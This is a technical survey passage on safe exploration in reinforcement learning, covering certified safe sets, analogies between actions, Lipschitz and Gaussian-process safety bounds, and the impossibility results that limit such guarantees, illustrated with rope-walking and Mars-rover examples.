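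Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with probability 0.9, to propose at most 1,000 bad policies. To meet the guarantee in either world, at least 1,001 of its first 2,001 proposals must be good in that world. No policy is good in both worlds, so no list of 2,001 proposals can meet this condition for both. But if p is 0.00005, there is a 90% chance in either world that no floor gives way in the first 2,001 samples, and then the algorithm receives the same data in both. On that data, it would have to produce a list that meets the condition for world 1 with probability at least 0.8, and a list that meets it for world 2 with probability at least 0.8. This is impossible, because the two events exclude each other and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The same argument works with a smaller p if the guarantee allows more than 1,000 bad policies.

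Alur and colleagues allow their learner to return to the start at any time, even after a failure, so the impossibility does not depend on failures ending training. It would also apply to a learner trained entirely in a simulator that did not reveal its probabilities.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They prove that such a goal is PAC-MDP learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the agent has met it. For example, "stay up for 100 steps" is learnable, but "always stay up" and "eventually reach the goal" are not.

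In their basic example, the agent waits in a state with two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p and the other leads to a bad state with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Until it has left the state at least once, it can't tell which action is which, and the best it can do is guess. To be right with probability 1 − δ in both versions of this world, it needs at least

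N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.05 that is 2,302 samples for p = 0.001 and 23,025 for p = 0.0001, with no upper limit as p shrinks. The bound applies even to a learner that can sample any action in any state without having to travel there. Yang and colleagues extend it to every goal that no fixed number of steps can decide, by building a pair of worlds in which meeting that goal amounts to reaching the good state. They also ran several published algorithms on examples of this kind, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate climbed steeply as p fell.

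The fixed number of steps limits how much risk a missed outcome can add. An overlooked risk of 0.00001 per step adds up to at most 0.1% over 100 steps, but with no limit on the number of steps, the missed outcome would be certain to happen eventually.

ASE's guarantee covers an unlimited future without contradicting these theorems, because its bound on the number of poor steps can grow with 1/τ. The PAC-MDP standard does not allow that dependence.

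More recently, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) studied how to check a given policy instead of finding one. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, they ask whether samples can confirm that the policy reaches a target with probability 1. The usual certificate gives every state a non-negative score that falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step until the agent reaches the target. In their example, the policy may lead the agent to a state from which it moves to the target with probability p at each step, where p is either tiny or zero. The agent eventually reaches the target if p is above zero, but is stuck forever if p is zero. Until the samples include a move from that state to the target, they fit both cases, so no procedure with a sample limit based on the problem's size can check a proposed certificate.

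Akshay and colleagues state the same result for producing a certificate, but their proof requires the learner to output no certificate when no valid one exists. Without that condition, a learner could guess that the exit is there, and in this example the guess would be correct for every p above zero.

Here, the outcome the agent has not yet observed is a good one, because it offers a way out. ASE has the same problem, since it must show that it can return from each new state-action pair with probability 1. Akshay and colleagues prove that knowing a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities solves the problem, as it does in ASE.

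### Ways round the impossibility

One way to avoid this problem is to change the goal. Yang and colleagues point to goals with a fixed time limit, and *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive result to objectives whose value depends less and less on the distant future, such as discounted reward. This doesn't cover "never fall", because a fall violates that goal just as much after a million steps as after one.

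Another option is to replace τ with different knowledge. Alur and colleagues cite an algorithm for temporal-logic goals that assumes the learner knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. With this knowledge, ASE would not need τ for safety, because its safety proof uses τ only to find the support. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) relies on a mixing time, which measures how soon the process settles into its long-run behaviour. This is usually no easier to know in advance than τ.

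One can also ask for less certainty about when learning is complete. In 2021 Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could converge to the best policy for every temporal-logic goal, given unlimited time. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) that Le and colleagues gave the first such algorithm in 2024. The paper offers a more direct algorithm for goals of reaching a target, which works by guessing τ. In stage k, the learner assumes that the smallest probability is 1/2ᵏ, allows itself an error probability of 1/2ᵏ, and computes a policy that would be within 1/2ᵏ of the best if the guess were right. Eventually the guess is small enough. The error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many later stages go wrong. From some stage on, every policy is exactly optimal, although the learner cannot tell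 when it has reached that stage.

The method in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) needs no guess at τ. It keeps a running estimate of each action's chance of leading to the target, without building a model of the transitions. It converges with probability 1 provided that the agent cannot stay forever in any region outside the final states. This condition rules out the initial safe set that ASE depends on, because the agent can stay in that set forever. Chang and Bansal note that a standard construction removes such regions by merging each one into a single state. However, that construction requires knowing which transitions are possible.

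Guessing does not help an agent that must be safe while it learns. If the true minimum is 0.001, the guesses in the first nine stages are all too high, and the first one low enough is 1/2¹⁰, in the tenth. In a simulator, a wrong guess wastes some computing time. An ASE agent that certified actions based on such a guess could take a fatal action in the first stage. Starting with a smaller guess would not remove this risk unless the agent already knew how small the guess had to be.

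## Judging actions the agent has never tried

An agent that knows τ can find the support of any action it can repeat often enough, but it cannot safely repeat a dangerous one. To certify the hop from home onto the high rope, it has to combine data about another action with outside knowledge that the two behave alike. ASE receives this knowledge as a list of analogies. Other methods assume that the world is smooth, so that neighbouring places are about equally dangerous. Either way, someone supplies the knowledge before the agent starts, and the safety proof holds only if that knowledge is correct.

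### What an analogy contains

Take an untried pair (s, a) and a practised pair (s̃, ã). For each next state s′ of the untried pair, a function α names the state that plays the same role for the practised pair. A number Δ between 0 and 2 then limits how much the matched probabilities differ in total:

Σ over s′ of | T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′)) | ≤ Δ.

(In full, α depends on both pairs as well as on s′.)

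The distance between two actions depends heavily on how α matches their next states. Walking from high rope 1 leads to high rope 2 or leaves the agent where it is, and walking from low rope 1 does the same on the low rope. The two actions have no next state in common, so a direct comparison would give a distance of 2, the maximum. When α matches each place on the high rope with the same place on the low rope, the distance is 0.

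When two pairs are unrelated, Roderick and colleagues let α point to a dummy state and set Δ to 1. No action leads to the dummy state, so the sum is the total probability of the untried pair's outcomes, which is 1, and the inequality holds whatever the two actions do. Such an entry cannot help certify anything, because 1 is always above τ/2.

In the platform game, the height of a jump depends on the surface: high on concrete, low on sand, and either with equal probability on ice. Δ is 0 for the same action on the same type of surface, and for the same action in the air. The island where the agent starts has all three surfaces and the other two are entirely concrete, so the agent can learn on the first island how jumps between the others will go. In the grid of islands, Δ is 0 for the same action in any two cells within five steps of each other. These analogies are correct because the experimenters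 wrote the rules of both worlds, so the experiments don't test what happens when an analogy is wrong.

Some earlier work speeds up planning by sorting similar states into groups and treating each group as one state. Roderick and colleagues decided against this simpler design because a state can be similar to its neighbours but not to states further away. In a row of ropes, each slightly looser than the last, Δ might be 0.05 between neighbours and 0.10 between ropes two places apart. If the agent can tolerate a difference of 0.075, it can use what it knows about each rope to judge the next one but not the one after that, and no division into groups captures this.

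### How an interval moves from one pair to another

When the agent copies observed frequencies from a practised pair to an untried one, it widens the interval from w(n) to w(n) + Δ. The wider interval is sufficient by the triangle inequality, because the frequencies are within w(n) of the practised pair's true probabilities, and those are within Δ of the untried pair's. This argument works only if α matches different outcomes with different counterparts, because otherwise the agent would count the same sampling error twice.

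If several pairs resemble the untried one, ASE uses the one with the smallest sum w(n) + Δ. It does not pool their data, so 1,000 tries at each of two identical pairs give no narrower an interval than 1,000 tries at one of them. ASE also considers the agent's own experience of the pair, with Δ = 0. Suppose the agent has practised a walk on the low rope 7,896 times, the number needed when Δ = 0.075 and δ = 0.05. The transferred interval for the high rope then has a width of just under 0.15. Once the agent has taken the same walk about 2,000 times on the high rope, the interval from those tries is narrower and replaces the transferred one.

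The sum w(n) + Δ must fall below τ/2, which is 0.15 for the two ropes, so a larger Δ requires more practice. The agent needs about 7,900 tries when Δ is 0.075, about 18,500 when it is 0.10, and more than half a million when it is 0.14. If Δ is 0.15 or more, no number of tries is enough.

### Every way back needs a counterpart

To certify the hop at home, the agent needs an analogy for the hop and must know how to get back, including the outcomes of every action it might take on the way. The assumption about familiar ways back guarantees that it can learn these outcomes.

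Let Z be any safe set that contains the initial safe set, and take any returnable pair at its edge, meaning that the pair's state is in Z but the pair itself is not. The assumption says that some harmless policy leads from that pair back to Z, and that every pair the policy might visit outside Z, including the one at the edge, has a counterpart inside Z with

Δ ≤ τ/4.

A limit of τ/4 leaves the other half of the permitted width for sampling error.

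The two-rope world meets this condition, because the agent can practise walking and stepping back on the low rope. Now suppose an assistant steadies anyone who steps back off the low rope. Nobody can then be sure that stepping back from high rope 1 works the same way, so this one pair has no counterpart. Stepping back from there does work, but the agent cannot know that.

This small gap keeps the agent off the high rope for good. Stepping back from high rope 1 is the only way home from the high rope, so the agent cannot certify the hop that takes it there. It can still learn from the low rope that walking to the goal platform and staying there would be harmless, but ASE certifies only pairs from which the agent can return. After practising every counterpart it does have, the agent runs out of useful things to try, marks the hop as unsafe and removes it from its plans. It then stays on and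 around the low rope forever with a reward of 0, although the safe-optimal policy is worth 16.1 from home.

The agent is still safe in this example, but a lemma in the other half of the theorem fails. Under this lemma, the agent never marks a returnable pair as unsafe. The proof follows the agent's search along a safe way back until the search reaches a pair whose counterpart needs more practice. Here the search instead reaches a pair with no counterpart and stops.

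Missing data further along the rope may matter less. If the missing counterpart were the one for stepping back from high rope 2, the agent could still certify the hop at home and the step back down. High rope 1 would then be in the certified set, so the agent could practise there. If stepping back is similar at both places on the high rope, that practice would supply the missing data.

Roderick and colleagues concede that the assumption may look stringent, since it must hold for every safe set the agent might build. They argue that a proof of near-optimal performance needs it, because the safe-optimal policy might visit any returnable pair. Earlier methods did not need it because they did not guarantee near-optimal reward.

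### Smooth safety functions

Many of those earlier methods use a different kind of similarity. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, whose agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state has an unknown safety value, and the agent must stay in states whose value is at least a threshold h. It can take noisy measurements of its current state's value.

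SafeMDP models the safety values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that turns measurements into an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every state, visited or not. The user chooses a kernel, a function that describes how closely the values at two states are related. The agent then uses the interval μ ± √β·σ for each state.

These intervals are reliable only if the safety function does not vary too sharply. The kernel defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and gives each function a norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. SafeMDP assumes a known bound B on the squared norm of the safety function. After t measurements, the theorem requires

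β = 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ),

where γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide about the function.

SafeMDP also assumes that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is a known Lipschitz constant. If these assumptions hold and the agent is given a safe place to start, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

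Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital model of a 120-by-70-metre area of Martian terrain, divided into one-metre cells. The simulated rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the researchers set the threshold at 25° for caution. In 525 rounds of measurement, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and took no unsafe action.

However, the rover test did not follow the theorem. With t = 525 and δ = 0.05, the formula makes β more than 238,000 times γ_t, but Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2. They explain that this aims at safety in each round instead of over the whole run. They used L only to choose where to measure, and they tuned the kernel's settings to get both safety and good exploration, which a rover already on Mars could not do by trial and error.

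### Certifying with a Lipschitz constant alone

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, drop the bound on the norm. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, also assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead, but it does not know the safety function g or the reward function. The agent needs a safe set of starting states, a limit on the noise in its measurements and a Lipschitz constant L that holds for both functions.

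To estimate the safety of a state s, the agent averages all measurements taken within a distance λ of it. The true values at those places can differ from g(s) by up to Lλ, so the margin of error is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as data accumulate. In the grid-world experiment, L was 0.08 and λ was 1, and each cell's average weighted measurements from the cell and its direct neighbours equally. With the noise level and δ used there, the margin is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it cannot fall below Lλ, which is 0.08.

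Let l(s′) be the lower end of the interval for a state s′ that the agent has already certified. A new state s passes the safety test if, for some such s′,

l(s′) − L·‖s − s′‖ ≥ h,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two states. It must also be reachable from the certified states and offer a way back to them. For a neighbouring cell in the grid world, L·‖s − s′‖ is 0.08. As the margin of error is at least another 0.08, the average at s′ has to exceed the threshold by at least 0.16 before the agent can certify the next cell.

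The safety proof is an induction, as for ASE. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct at all times. Assume that they are. The starting states are safe by assumption. If every state certified so far is safe and the agent certifies a new state s on the strength of s′, then

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L·‖s − s′‖ ≥ l(s′) − L·‖s − s′‖ ≥ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz assumption, the second holds because the interval for s′ is correct, and the third is the safety test. Every certified state is therefore safe, and the agent moves only between certified states.

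Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, a 2020 method based on Gaussian processes. On a 20 × 20 grid with random safety values and rewards, neither method entered an unsafe state, and both found similar rewards. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more steps but much less computing time. Its computation per measurement stays constant, whereas the total computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

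They also simulated a rover on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain near a crater. Slopes above 29° counted as unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the cells.

| Result on Martian terrain | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Computing time while exploring | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time while collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

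The count of 1,979 certified states is puzzling. It cannot be a number of cells, because a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600, and about 1,333 of these were safe. Murali and colleagues conclude from this count that their method finds nearly three times as many safe states. The difference in computing time does not depend on the count.

Neither SafeMDP nor CoLSAFE-MDP could replace ASE in the two-rope world, because both require known, deterministic transitions. They also base similarity on distance, whereas an ASE analogy can link two ropes at opposite ends of a city. However, they can discover which places are dangerous, while an ASE agent has to know this from its rewards.

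### What happens when the constant is wrong

The agent in CoLSAFE-MDP takes L as given and never checks it. For the Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues kept the settings from the grid world, including L = 0.08. The safety value there is minus the tangent of the slope, so if distance is again measured in cells, using this L means assuming that the ground never steepens from 25° to 29° between one cell and the next. They report no check that the terrain near the crater is that smooth.

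Suppose a rover stands on a 5° slope, and the next cell is a 40° crater wall from which it would fall and be destroyed.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Safety value where the rover stands, −tan 5° | −0.09 |
| Lower end of its interval after 100 measurements | −0.19 |
| The same, minus L = 0.08 for one cell's distance | −0.27 |
| Threshold, −tan 29° | −0.55 |
| True safety value of the crater wall, −tan 40° | −0.84 |

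Since −0.27 is above −0.55, the crater wall passes the safety test, as would any cell up to four cells away. The measurements are accurate and the interval for the rover's own cell is correct, so the permitted failure probability δ does not cover this accident. More measurements would make the problem worse by raising the lower end of the interval.

The true constant for this terrain is at least 0.75, the difference between the two safety values. But with L = 0.75, the rover could never leave its starting area. To certify a neighbouring cell, it would need a lower bound of at least −0.55 + 0.75 = 0.20, and even flat ground has a safety value of only 0. Any L above 0.55 has the same effect. So if there is a single steep edge anywhere on the map, either the constant is false or the rover can't leave its starting area. Murali and colleagues suggest local Lipschitz constants as future work, although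 their aim is to tighten the estimates. Local constants would let the rover move freely on the plain, but setting them would require knowing where the plain ends.

Small errors in L do less damage. If L is too low by 0.01, a neighbouring cell that passes the test can be at most 0.02 below the threshold, with 0.01 coming from the interval being too narrow and 0.01 from the step to the next cell. An engineer can allow for this by raising the threshold, as Turchetta and colleagues did when they chose 25° instead of 30°.

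A wrong analogy can mislead an ASE agent in the same way. Suppose again that wind gives every action on the high rope a 1% chance of a fatal fall, while the low rope is sheltered. The agent has the correct τ, now 0.01, but its designer overlooked the wind and set Δ to 0. The agent practises each walk on the low rope more than two million times, never falls, and certifies the high rope as safe. Its first crossing then has about a 2.8% chance of killing it.

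ASE has some protection against smaller mistakes in Δ. If only one of two matched pairs can have a certain outcome, the true distance between them is at least 2τ, because the probability of that outcome differs by at least τ and the other outcomes must offset the difference. The agent certifies a pair only if the Δ it was given is below τ/2, so a designer would have to understate the distance by a factor of more than four before the agent could overlook a possible outcome. In the wind example, the true distance is 0.02, and even a Δ as low as 0.005 would have blocked certification.

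### Can the agent learn the constant from data?

Researchers have argued about supplied constants mostly in safe Bayesian optimisation, the field from which SafeMDP took its method. Algorithms in this field look for the best setting of a machine or a treatment without trying an unsafe one. The standard algorithm, SafeOpt (2015), can move directly from any safe setting to any other, unlike a rover.

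Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has replaced the β that the theory requires with a rule of thumb, which voids the safety guarantee. SafeMDP's fixed value of 2 is one such replacement. Their variant, Real-β-SafeOpt, partly solves this by using newer bounds that are tight enough to compute and apply. But these bounds still contain the norm of the unknown function, and Fiedler and colleagues consider it very difficult to derive a limit on that norm from reasonable prior knowledge. The same group's follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), notes that an invalid limit led to significant safety violations in their earlier experiments. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms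 in practice while they depend on such a limit.

Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, an algorithm that avoids the norm by basing safety on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose what to try next. CoLSAFE-MDP takes a similar approach, which Murali and colleagues defend by arguing that a Lipschitz constant can be more intuitive to estimate from data than a norm. That is a fair point for an engineer who knows the machine or the terrain, but the constant must still be correct, as the crater example shows.

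In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) respond to the criticism by estimating the norm during exploration. At each round, their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements, computes the norm of each, and uses one of the largest as its bound. By their formula, 93 random functions are enough for 95% confidence that the bound is high enough with probability 95%. With that number, the algorithm uses the second-largest norm, unless a neural network trained on artificial examples outputs a higher one. The bound also replaces the Lipschitz constant. They prove that the algorithm is safe with high probability, and use it to tune controllers in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

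The proof by Tokmak and colleagues assumes that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. The user shapes that distribution, for instance by choosing the range of the random coefficients. If the generated functions mostly change gradually and the true one changes sharply in a region without measurements, the estimated norm will be too low. The method thus replaces a number that the user must know with an assumption about where the function comes from. That assumption may be easier to defend for a family of similar machines than for a single unknown landscape.

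The basic difficulty is that a finite set of measurements gives only a lower bound on how sharply a function varies. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) describes it as well known that a finite sample generally yields only an underestimate of the norm. The smoothest function that fits the data exactly has a norm no larger than the true function's, and this norm rises as data accumulate. Some heuristics extrapolate this rise to estimate its limit. Likewise, the steepest slope between any two measured points is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L.

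The 2026 paper studies functions that can be sampled without noise or danger, as when engineers build a fast approximation to an existing controller. The engineers can sample wherever the function might be steep. An exploring rover, however, has data only from places it has already certified. If those places are all on the plain, its estimate of L describes only the plain, but it will use that estimate to judge the crater wall.

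## Growing the safe set without getting stranded

By practicing on the low rope, the agent learns what each action on the high rope can lead to. It must then decide which of those actions to certify, and it has to judge groups of state-action pairs together because the safety of one pair can depend on another. Hopping from home is safe only if there is a safe action on high rope 1. Stepping back can fail and leave the agent on high rope 1, so it is safe only if high rope 1 is safe. Roderick and colleagues' Algorithm 2 handles this by starting with every pair that might be safe and removing the ones that fail a test.

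### Three tests, repeated until nothing changes

The candidates are all uncertified pairs that are harmless in themselves and whose supports the agent knows. The algorithm applies three tests to them in order:

1. **Reachability.** Keep a candidate only if the agent could get to it from the certified set by way of other candidates.
2. **Return.** Keep a candidate only if it has some chance of leading back to the certified set, directly or through other candidates that have passed this test.
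3. **Closure.** Remove any candidate with a possible outcome that leaves the agent no certified or remaining candidate action. One removal can expose another, so continue until there are no more.

The remaining pairs become the new candidates, and the algorithm runs all three tests again. It stops when a round removes nothing, then adds the remaining pairs to the certified set. Every round except the last removes at least one pair, so there can be at most one more round than there are pairs.

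### Hopping, walking and stepping back

In the two-rope world, 13 of the 27 pairs lie outside the initial safe set. Three of them are actions after a fatal fall and have negative rewards. If the agent has practised everything on and around the low rope, including hops, until it knows the supports of the other ten, all ten pass the reachability test. In the earlier run, it stopped practising hops after about 125 tries, too few to make them candidates.

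| Candidate | Possible outcomes | Return test | Closure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop at home | High rope 1, home | Pass | Pass |
| Walk on high rope 1 | High rope 2, high rope 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Back on high rope 1 | Home, high rope 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Hop on high rope 1 | Goal platform, fatal fall | Pass | Fail |
| Walk on high rope 2 | Goal platform, high rope 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Back on high rope 2 | High rope 1, high rope 2 | Pass | Pass |
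| Hop on high rope 2 | Goal platform, fatal fall | Pass | Fail |
| Back on the goal platform | High rope 2, goal platform | Pass | Pass |
| Walk or hop on the goal platform (two pairs) | Goal platform | Pass | Pass |

The hops on the high rope pass the return test because they may land on the goal platform, from which the agent can step back along the rope. They fail the closure test because they may also end in a fatal fall, after which no action is harmless. The next round removes nothing, so the certified set grows from 14 pairs to 22.

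A small change to the world shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose that stepping back from the second place on either rope can also make the agent fall, onto the mat from the low rope and to its death from the high one. The closure test now removes the step back from high rope 2 as well as the two hops. The seven remaining candidates are harmless, and no outcome leaves the agent without an action. But the removed step was the only way back from the far end of the high rope, so in the second round every pair on high rope 2 and the goal platform fails the return test. Walking from high rope 1 then fails the closure test, because it can take the agent to high rope 2, where no candidates are left. Only the hop at home and the step back from high rope 1 remain, so the agent may climb up and come down again but may not cross.

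### Why the enlarged set is closed and safe

The safety proof requires the certified set to remain a safe set as it grows. Roderick and colleagues prove this in Lemma 3 by induction over the runs of the algorithm. Each run adds only harmless pairs with known supports, and only after the closure test confirms that every outcome of these pairs leaves the agent an action in the enlarged set.

This proof doesn't use the reachability and return tests. An agent that skipped both would be just as safe, but it could end up in a state with no known way out.

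### From a chance of arriving to certainty

A closed set is communicating if the agent can get from any state in it to any other with probability 1 without leaving the set. Lemma 4 states that the certified set always has this property, even though the return test requires only a positive probability of getting back.

The proof concerns the final round, in which every candidate passes every test. The return test admits candidates one at a time, each because it can lead to a state that already has a route back to the old certified set. If the agent takes the action admitted first in each new state, it has some chance of reaching the old set from anywhere in the enlarged one. Because the old set was communicating, the agent can then reach any state in it. The reachability test provides routes from the old set to each new state. The agent therefore has some chance of getting from any state in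 the enlarged set to any other.

Lemma 5 turns this chance into certainty. There are finitely many states, so for any destination there are a number of steps H and a probability p > 0 such that the agent arrives within H steps with probability at least p, wherever it starts. If it does not arrive, it is still in the set, because the set is closed, and it can try again. The chance that it fails k times in a row is at most

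(1 − p)ᵏ,

which approaches zero as k grows.

On the high rope, an agent on the goal platform needs three successful steps back to get home, and the probability that its first three steps all succeed is 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance of getting home within three steps is at least as high from anywhere else in the certified set. The probability that the agent is still not home after 30 steps is therefore at most 0.657¹⁰, or 1.5%, and after 99 steps it is below one in a million. This argument requires that the agent can try again after a failed step, so it would fail for hopping, where the agent can fall to its death.

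It follows that every certified pair is returnable.

### Why the algorithm does not leave out too much

Lemmas 3 and 4 would hold even for an algorithm that never certified anything new. Lemma 6 rules out such an algorithm. It applies to an uncertified pair in a state that the certified set already contains, when some policy is sure to lead from the pair back to that set. If the agent knows the supports of all the pairs it might use on the way, the algorithm certifies the original pair and all the pairs on the way back. These pairs must also be harmless, a condition that Roderick and colleagues include in their proof outline but omit from the lemma.

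None of the tests can remove such a group of pairs. The agent can reach each pair by setting out on the route, and each has some chance of leading back because the route does. For the closure test to remove any of them, it would have to remove one first. At that point, each outcome of that pair would be either in the certified set or further along the route, where the next action is still a candidate. The pair would therefore pass the test, so no pair can be removed first and all of them stay.

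The lemma matters for performance because without it, an agent might have all the data it needs to prove its plan safe and still stay in its old certified set.

### True and false safe islands

Roderick and colleagues use the term "safe island" for a region where the agent can stay without harm but from which it knows no safe way back. A safe island is true if no safe way back exists, and false if there is one but the agent has not established that it is safe.

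Entering a true island does not count as a mistake in the theorem, because the theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy from its current state. For example, in the world where stepping back from high rope 2 can be fatal, the far end of the high rope is a true island. An agent there can do no better than go to the goal platform and stay.

An agent on a false island can lose reward forever. Suppose, as in the example of the assistant who steadies people, that the agent has no way to learn whether stepping back from high rope 1 is safe. The goal platform gives a reward of only 0.5 per step, and a second high rope, just like the first, leads from home to a platform that gives 1. An agent without the return test might go up the first rope to practise something and then be unable to justify stepping down. Staying on the first platform forever is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10. Going back and crossing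 the second rope, which is in fact safe, is worth about 13.6. If nothing on the island resembles the step the agent needs to learn about, it will never find out whether that step is safe.

The return test prevents this by keeping the agent off every island, true or false. It therefore mainly protects against lost reward, while closure protects against harm.

### The cost of ruling out one-way doors

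The return test also keeps the agent away from good places that it could enter safely but not leave safely. In the world where stepping back from high rope 2 can be fatal, the agent could safely hop up from home and walk to the goal platform. This plan is worth 16.1 from home. But the agent could not safely return once on high rope 2, so ASE never crosses and earns nothing.

This behaviour is still optimal under the theorem, because the benchmark is the safe-optimal policy, the best policy among those that never leave the set of returnable pairs. In this world, that policy is also worth 0. A guarantee of near-optimal performance is therefore little assurance that an agent will do well on a task whose goal requires an irreversible step, such as landing a probe on Mars.

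Roderick and colleagues chose this standard for practical reasons. If the standard allowed true islands, an agent might have to enter one to perform well, and it would first have to tell that island apart from a false one. It could do so only by examining every possible way back and showing that none was safe. Roderick and colleagues accept that an exhaustive algorithm could do this in theory, but consider it impractical in many settings.

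The return test is hardest to justify when the island contains the best reward in the environment. In the assistant example with the original rewards, an agent without the test would cross the high rope and collect 1 per step forever. It would have no reason to return home, so not knowing how to get there wouldn't reduce its reward.

### Safety as the ability to return home

Moldovan and Abbeel introduced the idea of defining safety as the ability to return home. They imagine that someone may recall the agent at any step, with the same small probability each time, for instance because a helicopter is running low on fuel. A policy is safe at level 0.98 if, when the recall comes, the agent can get home with probability at least 0.98.

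The agent has a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work, and it must choose a return policy without knowing which of them is true. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely worlds. Both have a way back, but it runs through a different place in each. Going out is unsafe because the agent doesn't know which way to take, even though it is certain that a way back exists. This is the same problem as a false safe island.

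They prove that imposing this requirement exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. The proof encodes a standard hard problem called 3SAT. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. In the corresponding world, the way home passes through one row of three gates for each clause. A gate opens only if its term is true, and the agent considers all combinations of truth values equally likely. An agent that has gone out therefore has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

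Moldovan and Abbeel state the theorem as a result about whether any safe policy exists, but their proof concerns one particular policy, which leaves home and waits outside. When the agent may stay at home, a safe policy always exists, so the hard part is telling whether a given outing is safe.

ASE avoids this difficulty because it certifies a state-action pair only after it knows the pair's support. It can then check for a way back in polynomial time.

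### A cheaper, stricter test

To get an efficient algorithm, Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact requirement with a stricter one that is easier to check. Simply planning with the average of all the worlds the agent considers possible can be badly wrong. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open, with probability 0.8, or always locked. In the average world, the gate opens on 80% of tries, so an agent that kept trying would be sure to get through eventually. In reality, the agent has a 20% chance of being locked out for good.

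Their method keeps the average world but adds a penalty for uncertainty to every action:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[ min(0, P(s, a, s′) − E[P(s, a, s′)]) ],

where P is the unknown transition probability and E is the average over the agent's belief. They prove that the chance of return calculated with this penalty is never higher than the true one. For the gate, σ is −0.32. If v is the calculated chance of getting home from in front of the gate, then

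v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method overstates the risk of failure by a factor of two, as Moldovan and Abbeel also found in a grid-world example.

The agent first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state. An exploration policy's safety score is the average of these chances at the time of recall, with a further penalty for uncertainty on the way out. The agent then looks for the policy that explores most among those whose score is at least the required level. Standard methods solve both problems efficiently.

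Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. The table shows how much each version reduced the uncertainty of its height map, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
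|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a return requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average world without the penalty did equally badly, even at a required level of 0.98. Getting stuck did not damage the rover but ended its exploration, so here too the ability to return helped the agent learn as well as keeping it safe. In random grid worlds with cliffs, requiring a way back also increased the share of the map that the agent explored.

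These levels do not limit the risk over the whole run. The algorithm replans at every step and treats the rover's current position as home, so small risks can accumulate over 15,000 steps. The method also relies on prior knowledge of how visible features, such as the heights of neighbouring squares, determine which moves are possible.

### When every action has only one outcome

The return requirement is easier to check in a deterministic world. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that does not know where its actions lead but knows that similar actions in similar states have similar results. The paper calls a state safe if the robot is sure it can reach an initial safe set from there.

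Suppose the robot has seen action a′ take it from state s′ to state s″. If it now takes action a in state s, it must land within a distance of

L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′)

from s″, where d measures distance and L_s and L_a are known Lipschitz constants. Each observed transition puts such a limit on where the untried action can lead, and only the places that satisfy all the limits remain possible. The robot adds s to its safe set if some action there has all its possible results inside the set. It repeats this until it can add no more states.

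The proof is short. Wherever the action takes the robot, it lands in the safe set, where it already has a way back. The guarantee has no failure probability because the observations are exact and the limits always hold if the constants are right.

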